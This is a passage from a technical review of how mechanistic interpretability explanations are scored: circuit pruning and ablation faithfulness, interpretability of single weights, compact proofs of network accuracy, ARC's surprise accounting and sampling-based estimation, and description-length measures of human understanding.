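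Counting bits helps explain how this can happen. If a model has 10,000 nodes, there are about 2²⁹¹ ways to choose 30 of them, so the choice can carry up to 291 bits. The nonsense task needs far fewer. Recording which of Drori's ten names are male takes 10 bits, and specifying two words from a vocabulary of 4,096 takes 24. The search could therefore encode the answer in its choice of nodes, even if the network never computed it. Counting only the circuit's edges doesn't show whether the information came from the network or from the search.

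Some nodes also changed their function after pruning. In one circuit, a node that was positive on male names in the full model became negative on female names after pruning. In another, an attention head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token. That circuit worked only because pruning had kept channels that respond almost exclusively to names.

Different runs of the search can produce different circuits. In a harder task, the model reads about two people and has to refer to the first with "him" or "her". Drori pruned on prompts where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's name or by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. Of 100 runs with different random seeds,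 77 reached the target loss, and many of those circuits got almost every same-gender prompt wrong.

Drori's circuits are not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because Drori set ablated nodes to zero instead of to their mean. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits. On the pronoun task, the circuit had about 10 nodes with zero ablation and around 100 with mean ablation. Changing the ablation method can therefore alter the measured size nearly as much as switching from dense to sparse weights did. Drori suspects that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, and concludes that researchers should not simply try to make circuits smaller at a given loss.

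Gao and colleagues argued that mean ablation is unlikely to make a network look more interpretable than it is, since disturbing the irrelevant nodes should hurt performance more often than help it. A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition disagreed, arguing that in a large network one can choose nodes to ablate whose effects cancel in exactly the right way, and so get almost any result with very few nodes left. They suggested ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets instead, as Bushnaq and colleagues do.

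A stricter test sets irrelevant nodes to any value they take on other text, not just their average. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to satisfy and say that their circuits are not fully faithful by that standard. A more lenient test can miss part of a circuit. Activation patching swaps activations between two paired prompts, and in the task about sets and strings both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the test misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Activation patching gave better scores, but Gao and colleagues found the circuits unsatisfying.

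### What single weights do

A circuit describes what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights on the kind of text the model was trained on. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions that might pick out those tokens. One function returns true if the token is "import" or "from".

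To score a function, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the function returned true, and then only where it returned false. They counted the weight as interpretable if switching it on where the function was true restored at least 75% of the lost performance, switching it on where the function was false restored at most 25%, and the function returned true on no more than half of all tokens. They then repeated the test on ten pieces of text that the language model had not seen, and counted a weight as interpretable only if its average score was reliably above the threshold.

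| Model | Passed on one new piece of text | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from the MLP layers. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these results. The four models ranked in the same order when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim changed the threshold or used a different language model, although changing the language model could move the rates by up to 30 percentage points. Weights with a large effect passed more often, about a quarter of the time in the sparse models.

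This result supports the idea that weight sparsity makes networks easier to understand, and it doesn't depend on pruning. But even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights failed the reliable test. The functions also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

Some of those failures may come from the language used for the explanations. One weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the probability of a closing quote while the string is still open. When the function explaining it could use only the current token, its best score was −0.98, where 1 is perfect. When the function could also use up to eight previous tokens, the score rose to 0.83, and the weight passed. The functions also can't express ideas such as "this word refers to a person", so a weight that depends on such an idea would fail even if its role were simple.

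Single weights can also show detail that a circuit diagram hides. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model looks like a plain digit detector, but its nine incoming weights include separate ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Explaining a weight takes far more bits than transmitting it. For this model, the median function has 186 characters, or about 1,500 bits at 8 bits per character. In the wide model of the earlier example, the sender can name an edge and give its value in 33 bits.

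## Can proofs and probabilistic arguments score an explanation?

A pruned circuit can solve a task in a way the full network does not, as Drori showed with the nonsense task, so a small circuit with a low loss may still be a bad explanation. A correct proof about the full network avoids this problem because its conclusion is true of that network. The simplest way to prove a small network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove nearly as much with far less work, and the work saved could serve as a measure of their understanding.

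### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems of the form "this network's accuracy is at least b" for networks small enough to check exhaustively. Each proof consists of a program that computes b from the network's weights and an argument that, whatever the weights are, the program never returns a number above the true accuracy. A program that always returns 0 meets this condition, but its bound is vacuous because accuracy can't be negative. A program that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy but needs the most computation. Between these extremes, researchers can use what they know about the network to shorten the computation, as long as they assume the worst about everything they don't know. The paper plots the number of arithmetic operations each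 proof requires against b divided by the true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues studied transformers with one layer, a single attention head and no MLP. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 networks from different random seeds, which reached an average accuracy of 0.9992, and ran 102 proof strategies on each.

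They first worked out how the networks do the task. The attention head, reading from the last position, attends more to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so if the input contains both 50 and 47, the 50 gets about 3.4³ ≈ 40 times as much attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers has almost no effect, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number around the attention head.

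The cubic proof uses only the network's division into these parts. Gross and colleagues prove that a network of this type gets the input 5, 50, 12, 47 right if it gets a set of simpler inputs right. These keep 50 as the largest number and 47 in last place, and use at most one other number, either 5 or 12. The proof therefore only has to check each combination of a largest number, a last number and one other, assuming the worst about their order. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, such combinations, and the computation required grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

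The other 100 strategies are sub-cubic. They avoid checking every combination by treating parts of the network separately and assuming the worst case for each. The table gives averages over the 151 copies, with the numbers of operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of 2.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy b | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
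| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention matrix | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The sub-cubic proof takes only 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof and loses another 25 points. The saving over brute force grows quickly with input length. By Gross and colleagues' formulas, adding a fifth number would multiply the operations needed for brute force by 80, but would increase those needed for the cubic proof by only about 60%.

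The "mean+diff" trick uses knowledge of the network to improve a bound without extra computation. Suppose the network adds two quantities, f and g, and y is either 0 or 1. Let f be 10y, and let g be −10y plus a tiny term that depends on something else. The sum is always close to 0, but adding the separate minimums of f (0, at y = 0) and g (about −10, at y = 1) gives a lower bound of about −10. If we know that g depends almost entirely on y, we can move its average for each y into f before taking the minimums, which brings the bound close to 0. In the table, the trick doubles the proven accuracy.

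### Unexplained dimensions and bits

Gross and colleagues also wanted to measure directly how much understanding each proof uses. They define a proof's unexplained dimensionality as the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely if the proof's assumptions about structure are right. Brute force assumes no structure, so each of the 64 output scores for each of the 2²⁴ inputs could be anything, which leaves 2³⁰ free parameters. The cubic proof assumes that the network's behaviour comes from five matrices, which have 12,800 entries in total, rounded to 2¹⁴ in the table.

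Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions generally took fewer operations, which Gross and colleagues take as suggestive evidence that short proofs require understanding. The relationship is stronger across the three main kinds of proof than among the sub-cubic ones. Simplifying the attention matrix halves the unexplained dimensions but doubles the operations, and the "mean+diff" trick doubles the bound without changing either number.

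Neither measure is a description length, which is how much a receiver has to be told. The cubic proof leaves over 12,800 matrix entries, and the network has only 8,320 parameters, so a description made of those entries would be longer than the network. The number of operations isn't the length of a message either, because a receiver who has the weights and a short program can repeat the computation. Proof length measures how much work it takes to become certain of the bound.

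Proofs can still show which explanation is more accurate. Several sub-cubic strategies treat the attention matrix as rank one, which is only approximately true. The same strategy proved a higher accuracy for those of the 151 copies whose matrices were closer to rank one. For the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation in proven accuracy between copies. A more faithful explanation therefore gave a better bound at the same proof length.

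Ayonrinde and Jaburi see compact proofs as a way to evaluate any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it. The clearest example is *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the 24 ways of reordering four objects. Two teams had published conflicting accounts of the algorithm that networks learn when trained to combine pairs of elements. The 2024 paper proposes a third account and turns all three into proofs. The new account gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs, and the paper concludes that it is an improvement.

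A comparison like this scores a proof, which is not quite the same as scoring an explanation. A loose bound may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that nobody has found the best way of using it. As with the search for small circuits, the result is only a limit on how good the explanation could look. The networks are also tiny, with 576 pairs to check for four objects and 14,400 for five, so checking every pair gives their accuracy without a short proof.

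### How small errors make a bound empty

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is the part of the network that researchers can't explain. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a pessimal ablation, in which they set the unexplained parts to whatever values worsen the network's performance most. This resembles the adversarial ablation that Bushnaq and colleagues use in training, except that their search stops after a fixed number of steps, while a proof has to cover every possible case.

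Worst-case error bounds grow quickly when errors pass through several layers. Suppose each layer adds an error of up to 0.1 and could, at worst, multiply the error it receives by 10. The bounds after one, two, three and four layers are then 0.1, 1.1, 11.1 and 111.1. But the errors might actually pass through at their original size and point in unrelated directions, so that the total after four layers is typically about 0.2. If the right answer beats the wrong ones by a margin of 20, an error of 0.2 is far too small to change the answer, but the bound of 111.1 is too large to prove that the answer is safe.

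Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a single layer, whose attention matrix is a product of several smaller matrices. A rank-one approximation of the whole product had a small error. But when they approximated each factor separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof's bound became trivial. Multiplying the matrices out would avoid this, but a short proof is supposed to save that work. They speculate that there may often be no short, human-understandable explanation of why such errors don't build up.

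The problem was still unsolved two years later. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses another limitation, that people had to write a new proof for every network and task. It gives a general procedure for turning any crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of several layers from one shared set of features. At each layer, the new bound on the error is the previous bound multiplied by the most the layer could amplify an error, plus the crosscoder's own error at that layer. The researchers tested this on a small language model trained on children's stories. The bounds for the whole model were vacuous, though they report that the bounds within a single MLP layer were not.

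Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron, because the proof counts only the feature that pushes each neuron most strongly. Suppose four features push a neuron by 3, 1, −1 and 0.5. Ignoring the last three changes the sum from 3.5 to 3, an error of only 0.5. But a proof that can't rely on those three cancelling has to allow for an error of 2.5, the sum of their sizes.

Penalizing all but the strongest feature during crosscoder training makes the explanation easier to use in a proof, but a heavy penalty makes it a worse account of the network. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total on average. The penalty raised its share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% with about 20% more reconstruction error. In one layer, with a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved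 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. With a penalty five times as strong, the full reconstruction recovered only about half as much performance as it did without one.

### Presuming a lack of structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that such proofs can ever cover large networks. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton argues that proof is too strict a standard. A proof has to account for every way in which parts of the network might interact, including those incidental to the network's behaviour, and proving that there is no structure is often very hard. Mathematicians believe, for example, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but nobody has proved it.

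ARC instead assumes there is no structure until someone points some out, and makes its best guess on that basis. It calls such an estimate a heuristic explanation. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives a best guess of 1/10 for the share of zeros. In the four-layer example, assuming the errors are unrelated gives an estimated total of 0.2, whereas the proof could only guarantee 111. The estimate may be wrong, and anyone who finds that the errors reinforce each other can revise it. ARC hopes that a thorough search for structure will make the conclusion reliable.

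Researchers who study circuits already reason this way. If one neuron detects curves and connects strongly to a second neuron in a later layer, they conclude that the second neuron responds to curves too. They have not ruled out a third neuron that cancels the effect, but they assume there is none unless someone finds it. For the networks that find the largest of several numbers, ARC built a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms that the proof has to bound. Hilton reports that its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

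A heuristic explanation needs a different score, because there is no guaranteed bound to compare. Hilton proposes surprise accounting. Surprise is the number of bits by which an observation was unexpected, minus log base 2 of its probability, and the score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and could easily have been otherwise. The surprise given the explanation is how unexpected the network's behaviour remains to someone who knows those facts. The two terms correspond to proof length and the tightness of the bound, but both are in bits, so they can be added. By this standard, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of memorized facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

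### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's example is a circuit of logic gates. The same eight TRUE/FALSE inputs feed two trees of seven gates each, and a final gate combines the two results. Every gate is an AND or an OR, and any value may pass through a NOT before entering a gate. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each has one bit of surprise. The empty explanation adds no surprise, so the total is 256 bits.

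Now suppose someone notices that the final gate is an OR. This adds 1 bit of surprise, since the gate could have been an AND. An OR is FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, which happens a quarter of the time for random inputs, so each TRUE output now has a probability of 0.75. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits, and the total is 107.25 bits. This explanation is not a proof, because it doesn't rule out FALSE outputs.

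The next pattern is in the NOTs. Each value entering a gate in the top tree has a counterpart in the bottom tree. In the first layer, exactly one value in each pair passes through a NOT, while in later layers either both do or neither does. There are 15 pairs, counting the two values that enter the final gate, so noticing this adds 15 bits to the explanation.

The pattern means that matching gates in the first layer always receive opposite values, a correlation of −1. The gates' outputs are less strongly opposed. If a gate's two inputs are equal, AND and OR both return that value, and the counterpart gate returns the opposite. If the inputs differ, OR returns TRUE and AND returns FALSE, so the output depends only on the type of gate, and nobody has yet noticed any link between the gate types in the two trees. Each layer therefore halves the correlation, which is −0.5 after the first layer,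 −0.25 after the second and −0.125 at the final gate. The probability that both inputs of the final OR are FALSE falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.875 ≈ 0.219, which makes the probability of TRUE 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits, and the total is 107.17 bits.

The last pattern is that wherever one tree has an AND, the other has an OR. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. The opposite of "a AND b" is "NOT a OR NOT b", so with the NOTs arranged as they are, the bottom tree always computes the opposite of the top one. One of the two results is always TRUE, so the final OR is too. The outputs are no longer surprising, and the total is 23 bits.

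| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Chance of TRUE per input | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, and the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, and the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top tree at random, copying it in negated form and joining the two with an OR. This fixed exactly the 23 choices that the explanation lists. He suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour, and where the two match, as here, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Describing the whole circuit takes 45 bits, one for each of the 15 gates and one for each of the 30 places where a NOT could be, so the explanations with totals of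 about 107 bits are longer than a full description of the circuit.

The pattern of NOTs is essential to the final explanation, but on its own it adds 15 bits and saves only 15.08. With fewer than 255 outputs to explain, it would have increased the total. ARC plans to search for explanations automatically by gradually reducing total surprise, but a search that accepted only clear improvements could stop at the OR gate and never reach 23 bits.

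Nobody can check every input of a real network, so the behaviour to explain has to come from a sample. Suppose someone had tried only 54 of the circuit's 256 inputs and seen TRUE each time. Noticing the OR gate would give a total of 23.4 bits, and the full explanation would still give 23. The full explanation would therefore be the best one, and it implies that the other 202 outputs are TRUE as well. Hilton suggests using the method this way for rare failures. Researchers would look for the best explanation of why a network fails less than once in a million samples, then use it to calculate how likely failure is.

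### Surprise accounting and minimum description length

The two terms closely resemble the two parts of a two-part code, and readers of Hilton's post asked whether surprise accounting is minimum description length under another name. Hilton answered that the two share a basic idea but solve different problems. Minimum description length selects a model for a set of data. If the data are the 256 outputs, it selects the simplest circuit that produces them, one that always outputs TRUE. A heuristic explanation has to explain why the circuit we were given, with all its gates, behaves as it does.

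This answer is right about the question being asked, though the arithmetic is the same in both cases. Surprise accounting allows only explanations built from facts about the circuit's structure. This excludes "the circuit always outputs TRUE", even though that is an exact and very short explanation of what the circuit does. Gauderis and colleagues impose a similar restriction by requiring an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's own. Surprise accounting is therefore best seen as a version of description length with such a restriction built in.

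It also shares the main weakness of description length, that the count depends on a choice made beforehand. Noticing the OR gate has a surprise of 1 bit only because Hilton assumes that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. The set of alternatives, with their probabilities, is called the reference class. If the final gate had been equally likely to be any of the 16 functions of two TRUE/FALSE values, the surprise would be 4 bits. If half the circuits in the class consisted of a tree and its negated copy, joined by an AND or an OR, the whole explanation would take 2 bits, not 23. Someone who chose the class after seeing the circuit could pick "circuits that always output TRUE", which would bring the total to zero without explaining anything.

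Hilton's example also combines two reference classes. The 256-bit figure treats each output as a separate coin flip, so all 2²⁵⁶ possible tables of answers are equally likely. The 23-bit figure treats the gates and NOTs as coin flips, which allows only 2⁴⁵ circuits. At least one in 2²³ of these circuits always outputs TRUE, because all 23 facts hold by chance that often. Against this class alone, the behaviour was at most 23 bits surprising even before anyone had explained it, but discovering this directly would mean checking some 35 trillion circuits. The drop from 256 bits to 23 is therefore real only for a reasoner with limited computing time, which is the kind ARC has in mind.

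Hilton acknowledges that the reference class is an obstacle to making the method precise. ARC wants to allow explanations that combine several classes or rest on subjective ones, and in 2024 he described the central problem as unresolved. That October, ARC researchers took a different approach in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), proposing that any good procedure for turning arguments into estimates should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, a procedure that estimates a 0.75 chance of TRUE shouldn't also expect that learning about the NOTs will, on average, raise that estimate. The paper gives two formal versions of this principle, but it also shows obstacles to building an accurate procedure in two estimation problems.

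### Surprise accounting on trained networks

ARC has since applied surprise accounting to trained networks, but only very small ones. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts an explanation as full understanding if its total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the network. That number is at most the number of bits in the weights.

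The smallest network that ARC works through has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It gets this wrong only about once in 13,000 tries. The network chooses between the positions by the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive but differ between six regions of the input space. In four of the regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. In the other two, which contain the line where x₀ = x₁, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they match to within about 1 part in 2¹¹. ARC counts the surprise as follows:

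- 14 bits for the signs of the 10 parameters and for whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

The explanation predicts the error rate almost exactly, so it leaves close to zero surprise, and the total is about 40 bits. Ten parameters at 32 bits each would take 320 bits. ARC finds it plausible that training needed about 40 bits of optimization to make the coefficients match so closely, and is "relatively comfortable" in calling this a full understanding. But nobody measured the bits of optimization, and the 40-bit count again depends on a reference class. This one treats each sign as equally likely to be positive or negative, and gives a match to 1 part in 2¹¹ a probability of 1 in 2¹¹.

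This method checks the regions one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a 32-parameter network with 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, 16 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 95.3% on lists of ten numbers, and ARC does not fully understand it. The researchers worked out what five of the neurons do. One tracks the largest number read so far, excluding the latest. Using the same idea, they built a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate its accuracy adequately. By surprise accounting, these findings are incomplete because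 they don't account for the 95.3%, though many interpretability papers would present them as an explanation.

### From surprise to sampling

ARC now uses surprise accounting mainly to define full understanding. *Competing with sampling* describes the more concrete test ARC has moved to for practical work. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate this average at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

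The algorithm has to be mechanistic, meaning it may not assume that untried inputs resemble those it has tried, though ARC has no formal definition of the term. If such an algorithm is given only the fact that the circuit in Hilton's example ends in an OR, and it finds that 54 inputs give TRUE, it should count those 54 and keep its estimate of 0.75 for the other 202. The average is then 0.80, whereas sampling would give an estimate of 1. To reach 1, the algorithm needs the explanation with all the patterns.

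An explanation could state the network's average output for the algorithm to repeat, which is another form of the lookup table. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, which the explanation can't depend on, and requires the algorithm to be accurate on average over that input's values.

Good estimates matter most for rare events. Suppose a network fails only when three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a failure. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work in this area, reports that methods using a network's internals were better than plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, although sampling that seeks out the rare cases did better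 still.

ARC's largest result so far concerns untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* and the accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), estimate the average output of networks with random weights without running them. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate averages, variances and higher-order correlations for each layer from those of the layer before. On networks with 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons, it matched the accuracy of sampling, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. It could also estimate some probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect, with errors under 30%. The program often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers hadn't optimized it for their hardware.

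These methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC has opened a contest to improve on them, with at least $100,000 in prizes, starting with random networks of 8 hidden layers. The algorithm also doesn't work on trained networks, because training can make particular higher-order correlations important and the algorithm would need an explanation to identify which ones to follow. ARC says it would consider merely matching sampling a major research breakthrough for most of the larger networks in its collection, including the one with 432 parameters.

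The explanations ARC hopes for do not have to make sense to people, because only an algorithm has to use them. They could be as long as the network and just as hard to read. ARC says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

ARC's current ideas about what such an explanation would contain also involve description length. The weights of a trained network are unusual among all possible weights, but they might be typical of some more structured distribution, and a short description of that distribution could serve as the explanation. One ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, compares this to sophistication, a concept from the theory of computation. The sophistication of an object is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the object looks like a random member. This would be a principled way to choose a reference class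 that takes the length of the class's description into account. But the researcher calls these thoughts "half-baked" and says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

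## Is a shorter description easier for a person to understand?

ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use, so people don't need to be able to read them. Most of the other proposals are meant to help people, and they rely on shorter descriptions being easier to understand. But zipping a novel makes it shorter, and nobody can read the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that understanding something is closely tied to compressing it, but they accept that a zip file may bring no more understanding than the original. In their view, explanations are the compressions that help someone understand.

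A network can have a description much shorter than its zipped weights and still be opaque. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned using only the rules of the game and a training algorithm. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that both are simple to describe, although the trained models are large and play at a superhuman level. If someone can repeat the training run exactly, then the rules, the training program and its random seed completely describe the trained network. This description leaves no error unexplained and is far shorter than the weights, but it doesn't help anyone see why the network prefers one move to another. Requiring a description to reproduce the network's intermediate steps wouldn't rule this one out, because someone could rerun the training, run the network and read off every step.

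### The language of the description

The usual definition of the shortest possible description is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string x and then stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where U is the programming language and |p| the length of the program p in bits. Changing the language changes K(x) by at most a constant C that doesn't depend on x, so it matters less and less as the data grow. But a trained network is one finite object, and C can be larger than any difference we want to measure.

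Suppose the shortest programs for networks A and B in language U take 4,000 and 5,000 bits. We can define a new language V in which the program "0" outputs network B, and any program that starts with 1 runs the remaining bits as a program in U. Network B now takes 1 bit and network A takes 4,001, so their ranking reverses. V can still express everything that U can, and the constant that bounds the difference in description length between the two languages is 4,999 bits.

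V is contrived, but ordinary languages differ in the same way on a smaller scale. For example, a language with a built-in Fourier transform gives a shorter description of any network that uses one.

No language can give every network a short description, because there are too few short strings. Finzi and colleagues give the standard result that fewer than one in 2^c of all n-bit strings have a program shorter than n by c bits or more. If researchers choose a code before they see the network and it still saves 100 bits, the network almost certainly has some structure that the code exploits. Whether a person would recognise that structure depends on how closely the code matches the way that person thinks.

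The definition of description length could take into account what the reader already knows. In conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(x|y), the program also receives y, which could stand for that knowledge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly define the conciseness of an explanation as its length in bits under a background theory. But no one can write down everything a person knows, so in practice researchers choose a code for convenience, just as they choose a reference class in surprise accounting.

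### Two costs

Gauderis and colleagues respond to this problem by counting the reader's work separately. They draw a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, in which each box stands for a component, such as a matrix. The representation complexity is the number of bits needed for the wiring diagram D and for each component f:

L_rep = L(D) + Σ L(f).

The interpretation complexity, L_int, is the number of bits needed to describe how the components' behaviour translates into terms a person understands. Unlike L_rep, which depends only on the model, L_int also depends on the reader, and it grows with the gap between what the components do and the concepts the reader already has.

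Gauderis and colleagues prove that the two costs together bound the length of the explanation:

L(explanation) ≤ L_rep + L_int.

The proof relies on the fact that a receiver can work out the explanation from these two descriptions. The components and wiring determine the network's behaviour, and applying the interpretation to that behaviour gives the explanation.

One worked example is a linear classifier that reads 64 features and scores two animals and two colours. Its description uses 8 bits per parameter and 16 bits per box or wire.

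| How the classifier is drawn | Boxes and wires | Parameters | L_rep in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Three matrices, with the colour part also reading the animal part's input | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Three matrices, with the colour part separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

Separating the colour part saves 80 bits, 16 for a wire and 64 for eight weights. This restructuring lowers the total cost only if the interpretation complexity rises by no more than that. Gauderis and colleagues call this the parsimony criterion. For a model M restructured into M′, it is

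L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M).

A ten-letter label takes 80 bits at 8 bits per character. Gauderis and colleagues argue that separating the colour part does not make the model harder to interpret. This seems right, but they don't measure interpretation complexity in bits. The weight-sparse models give a rough idea of its size, since explaining when a single weight mattered typically took about 1,500 bits, while sending the weight took 33. If translation into human terms usually takes this many bits, methods that count only the representation leave out most of the total.

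The parsimony criterion also compares upper bounds on the length of explanations, not the explanations themselves. If M and M′ behave identically and the reader interprets their behaviour in the same way, then by the paper's definitions their explanations are the same and have the same shortest possible length. Restructuring the model shortens only the route to the explanation. A shorter route may be what matters to a reader, who has to follow it, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

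### When compression must help

Suppose we have three ways of decomposing the same network, with the costs below.

| Decomposition | Representation | Interpretation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| B | 900 | 250 | 1,150 |
| C | 800 | 500 | 1,300 |

Going from A to B saves 100 bits of representation and adds 50 bits of interpretation, so the total falls by 50 bits. Going from B to C saves another 100 bits of representation but adds 250 of interpretation, so the total rises by 150. Someone who counted only the representation would choose C, which has the highest total.

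Gauderis and colleagues call a code comonotonic if a decomposition with a shorter representation is always at least as easy to interpret as one with a longer representation. Under such a code, any compression meets the parsimony criterion. In the table, a comonotonic code would have to give A the shortest representation and C the longest, so designing one would require already knowing how easy each decomposition is to interpret.

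The condition therefore assumes that shorter descriptions are easier to interpret, which critics of description length doubt. Gauderis and colleagues reply that none of their formal results assume this. Instead, the investigator builds the belief into the code by giving short descriptions to the kinds of structure they expect people to understand, such as sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical ones. The earlier requirement of independent additivity is a similar restriction. Gauderis and colleagues say that if the belief is wrong for some network, no compression will succeed, and the investigator will learn from this that the parts have no simpler interpretation.

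The reply is logically valid, but it applies only if the code is comonotonic. A code can favour sparse structures and still compress a network into parts that are harder to read, as in the step from B to C. This happens in feature absorption, which shortens the message when the sender codes each feature separately but leaves the general feature with a misleading label. This problem can't be detected from the bit count alone. A failed search is also inconclusive, because it may have missed a better decomposition.

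Gauderis and colleagues suggest that readers who don't share the belief can treat it as a hope instead. If the hope is misplaced, the code is longer than necessary, but the guarantees about its worst-case length still hold. Those guarantees cover only the number of bits, so they would hold equally for a code that no one could read.

### Explanatory optimism

The belief behind the condition is called the principle of explanatory optimism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a network uses with those a person understands. A person can learn some of the network's unfamiliar concepts with effort or a good explanation. Others might be impossible to translate into human terms, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts. If alien concepts are important to what a network does, a short, accurate description of it can still make no sense to anyone.

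Under the strong version of the principle, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class", given enough time, concise explanations and tools such as external memory. The weak version replaces "everything" with "most important behaviour". Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either version is true, define the complexity class or explain how to measure "most". They ask others to formalise the principle and try to prove it. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak version, and that researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes it.

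Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and by analogy, perhaps some minds can understand anything that other minds of the same class understand. The analogy is limited because a person can simulate something without understanding it. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out every multiplication in a network by hand, but this would explain the network no better than a list of all its weights.

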